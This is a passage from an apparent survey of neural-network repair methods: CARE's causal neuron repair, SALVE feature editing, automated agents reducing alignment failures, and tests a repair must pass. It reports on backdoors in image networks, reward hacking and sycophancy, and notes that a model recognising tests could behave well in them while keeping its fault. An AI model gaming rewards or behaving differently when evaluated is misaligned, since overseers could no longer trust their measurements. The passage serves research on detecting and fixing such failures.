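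Another fault was in the program running the agent, not in the models' weights. In 45% to 67% of cases, three models asked again about something the user had already answered. The program hadn't shown the models their own earlier questions, and the problem disappeared once it did.

### CARE: find the responsible neurons, then adjust them

Causality-based repair tries to make localisation useful by ranking neurons according to their effect on the fault itself. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, present a method called CARE. Somebody first specifies a property that the network should have, such as treating men and women alike, and a measure y of how badly it violates this property. For fairness, y is the difference between the network's outputs for two people who are identical except for gender. CARE then works as follows:

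1. It tests the network and stops if the property already holds.
2. It fixes one hidden neuron at a value β, runs the network on many sampled inputs, and averages the unwanted behaviour. This estimates E[y | do(x = β)], the neuron's effect on the violation. It repeats this for every hidden neuron.
3. It ranks the neurons by this effect and selects the top 10%.
4. It searches for better weights for the selected neurons using particle swarm optimisation. Twenty candidate sets of weights move through the space of possible values, each drawn towards the best point it has found and the best point any of them has found.
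5. It tests the property and the accuracy again, and reports failure if the property still doesn't hold or accuracy has fallen by more than three percentage points.

The search minimises

(1 − α) × unwanted behaviour + α × (1 − accuracy),

where α sets the relative importance of accuracy. With α = 0.8, losing two points of accuracy is worthwhile only if it removes more than eight points of unwanted behaviour.

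In the main example, a network with 139 neurons predicts whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. The probability of a favourable prediction differed by 1.3 percentage points between men and women, above the researchers' limit of 1 point. CARE selected 13 neurons and adjusted their weights, which reduced the difference to 0.7 points and lowered accuracy from 88% to 86%.

Sun and colleagues also used CARE to remove backdoors, which are hidden rules that make an image network give a chosen answer when a small pattern appears in the picture, and to stop networks for aircraft collision avoidance from violating safety rules. To find out whether localisation mattered, they ran the same search on neurons chosen in other ways. These are the averages of their results for individual networks:

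| Neurons the search could adjust | Unfairness removed | Accuracy lost in fairness repairs | Backdoor attacks stopped | Safety violations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by causal effect | 62% | 1.5 points | 99% | 99.8% |
| Same number, chosen by gradient | 74% | 17.8 points | 27% | 36% |
| Same number, chosen at random | 74% | 11.8 points | 6% | 24% |
| All | 68% | 20.1 points | 36% | 74% |

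Adjusting randomly chosen neurons removed more unfairness than adjusting the ones CARE chose, but it also greatly reduced accuracy. A network can become perfectly fair by giving everybody the same answer, so the fairness and accuracy columns have to be read together. On the other two tasks, CARE's choice was much better.

This is good evidence that causal ranking helps this kind of search, but weaker evidence that a local repair beats retraining. The search over all neurons had only as much time as CARE and stopped before converging. It also used a swarm of 20 candidates, which handles large numbers of weights far worse than backpropagation. The comparison with gradients is uneven for fairness, because the gradient method ranked neurons by their effect on the favourable output, while CARE ranked them by their effect on unfairness. CARE also measures neurons one at a time, so it can miss two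 that compensate for each other.

### SALVE: editing a feature instead of a neuron

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so adjusting it can have side effects. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in an image classifier, then permanently changes the weights that depend on a chosen feature. If c is the feature's contribution to one activation, each final-layer weight w on that activation becomes

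w′ = w × max(0, 1 − α|c|),

or w × (1 + α|c|) to strengthen the feature. With c = 0.5, a strength of α = 1 halves the weight and α = 2 removes it.

Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced the classifier's accuracy on churches to nearly zero and barely affected the other nine classes. Suppressing a "tower" feature hardly affected churches but made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps, some of which are tall and column-shaped. It also made the network slightly better at recognising chainsaws, which suggests that the network had learned to treat towers as evidence against chainsaws.

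SALVE also estimates how strongly a prediction depends on a feature. The critical threshold is the smallest α at which the class's score, leaving out a constant term, falls to zero. For weak edits, it is approximately

α_crit ≈ Σ wx / Σ |c|wx,

where x is the activation and both sums run over all activations. A low threshold means that suppressing the feature quickly eliminates the evidence for that class.

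Making a network unable to recognise churches demonstrates control but doesn't repair anything. Flovik also found that ROME and a temporary change to the activations suppressed classes about as well. SHIFT came closer to a repair by making the biography classifier rely much less on gender. Suppressing Llama's multiplication feature corrected an answer, but only in one calculation and without changing the weights.

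### Automated researchers that weren't told the cause

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested how far repair can get when it starts from behaviour alone. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had to reduce ten kinds of failure in small language models, one kind at a time. Some of these are faults in the mechanism. In sycophancy, for example, a model's answer depends on what the user believes, and in social bias it depends on somebody's demographic group. (An earlier system, described by Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak automatically.)

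For each failure, the agents received a description of the unwanted behaviour, the names of three to five benchmarks with the model's current scores, a set of rules, and a survey, written by other agents, of earlier research. The briefing didn't include the failure's cause or its location in the network. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. They could see each other's results, but they couldn't use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. In total, they proposed 1,601 methods.

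The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. For example, fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. A method was disqualified if the model did clearly worse on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

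The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The improvements also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in most cases to open-ended conversations with the auditing agent Petri. The best methods also beat ideas from 28 human researchers, but the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent team's score was the best of about 150 attempts.

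Most of these methods didn't rely on knowing the cause. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer some answers to others. The exception was jailbreaks, where the methods combined training with edits to an internal direction that earlier research had linked to refusals. The agents also benefited from what people already knew about each failure. In a single comparison on sycophancy, removing the literature survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%.

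A good benchmark can therefore replace internal localisation, at least for reducing how often a failure occurs. But somebody must first recognise the failure and build a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents otherwise have nothing to optimise, and they didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

### What a repair has to pass

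Research on editing normally tests whether the edited model gives the new answer, gives it for paraphrases too, and behaves as before on unrelated prompts. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) calls these tests success, generality and locality. A repair should pass all three, but it can do so while the fault remains.

A repair succeeds only if the fault is also gone under interventions that the repair didn't use. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edits with negation. After an edit about a person's mother tongue, changing "is" to "is not" in the prompt made little difference. The edits had apparently added a new shortcut from the person's name to a language without changing what the model treated as true. An edit's success can also depend on the length of the answer. For one of Park and Jo's models, about 98% of the answers in a standard editing benchmark were a single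 token (a word or part of a word). Edits worked well on these but much less well on longer answers, because the editing method had prepared the model only for a completely blank answer and not for a partly filled one.

CARE's backdoor results need the same kind of check. The researchers assumed the attacker's pattern was unknown, so they measured the attacks before and after the repair using an approximate reconstruction of it. To show that the backdoor is gone, they would also have to test the original pattern and variations of it. Chen and colleagues used several benchmarks because they found that optimising for a single one didn't produce improvements that generalised.

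A repair has to leave other behaviour intact, including the behaviour most similar to the fault. For example, stopping an agent from asking unnecessary questions should not stop it from asking necessary ones. Coarse measures can miss such damage. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of edits to moral judgements, first checked only whether answers to neighbouring questions stayed the same. This hid differences between editing methods, so the researchers measured changes in the answers' probabilities instead. The unrepaired model also needs to be tested in the same setup as the repaired one. Zavattari and colleagues found that a bug had made one of their original models look worse than it was, which had exaggerated the benefit of every repair.

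A repair can also move a fault to another variable. Suppose all the red shelves are in aisle 4, and engineers remove shelf colour from the warehouse network and retrain it on ordinary records. The network can learn to forecast falls from the aisle number instead. Changing the colour in the input no longer affects the forecast, so the network passes the original test. But it now forecasts a fall probability of 0.64 for any package moved to aisle 4, when the true value is still 0.40. A checker therefore has to intervene on other variables correlated with the original cue. Zavattari and colleagues saw a different fault appear after a repair. Training all of a model's layers to stop unnecessary questions sometimes made it repeat questions that the user had already answered. They had earlier fixed this same problem by changing the program around the agent.

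Finally, a repair may only have made the fault harder to detect. Briefly retraining the model can reveal this, because a fault that returns after a few examples was probably suppressed, not removed. A detector that guided the repair can't reliably confirm that the repair worked. The investigator model in Barez's proposal had the same problem. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model more likely to recognise that it was being tested. A model that recognises tests could behave well in them and keep the fault elsewhere.
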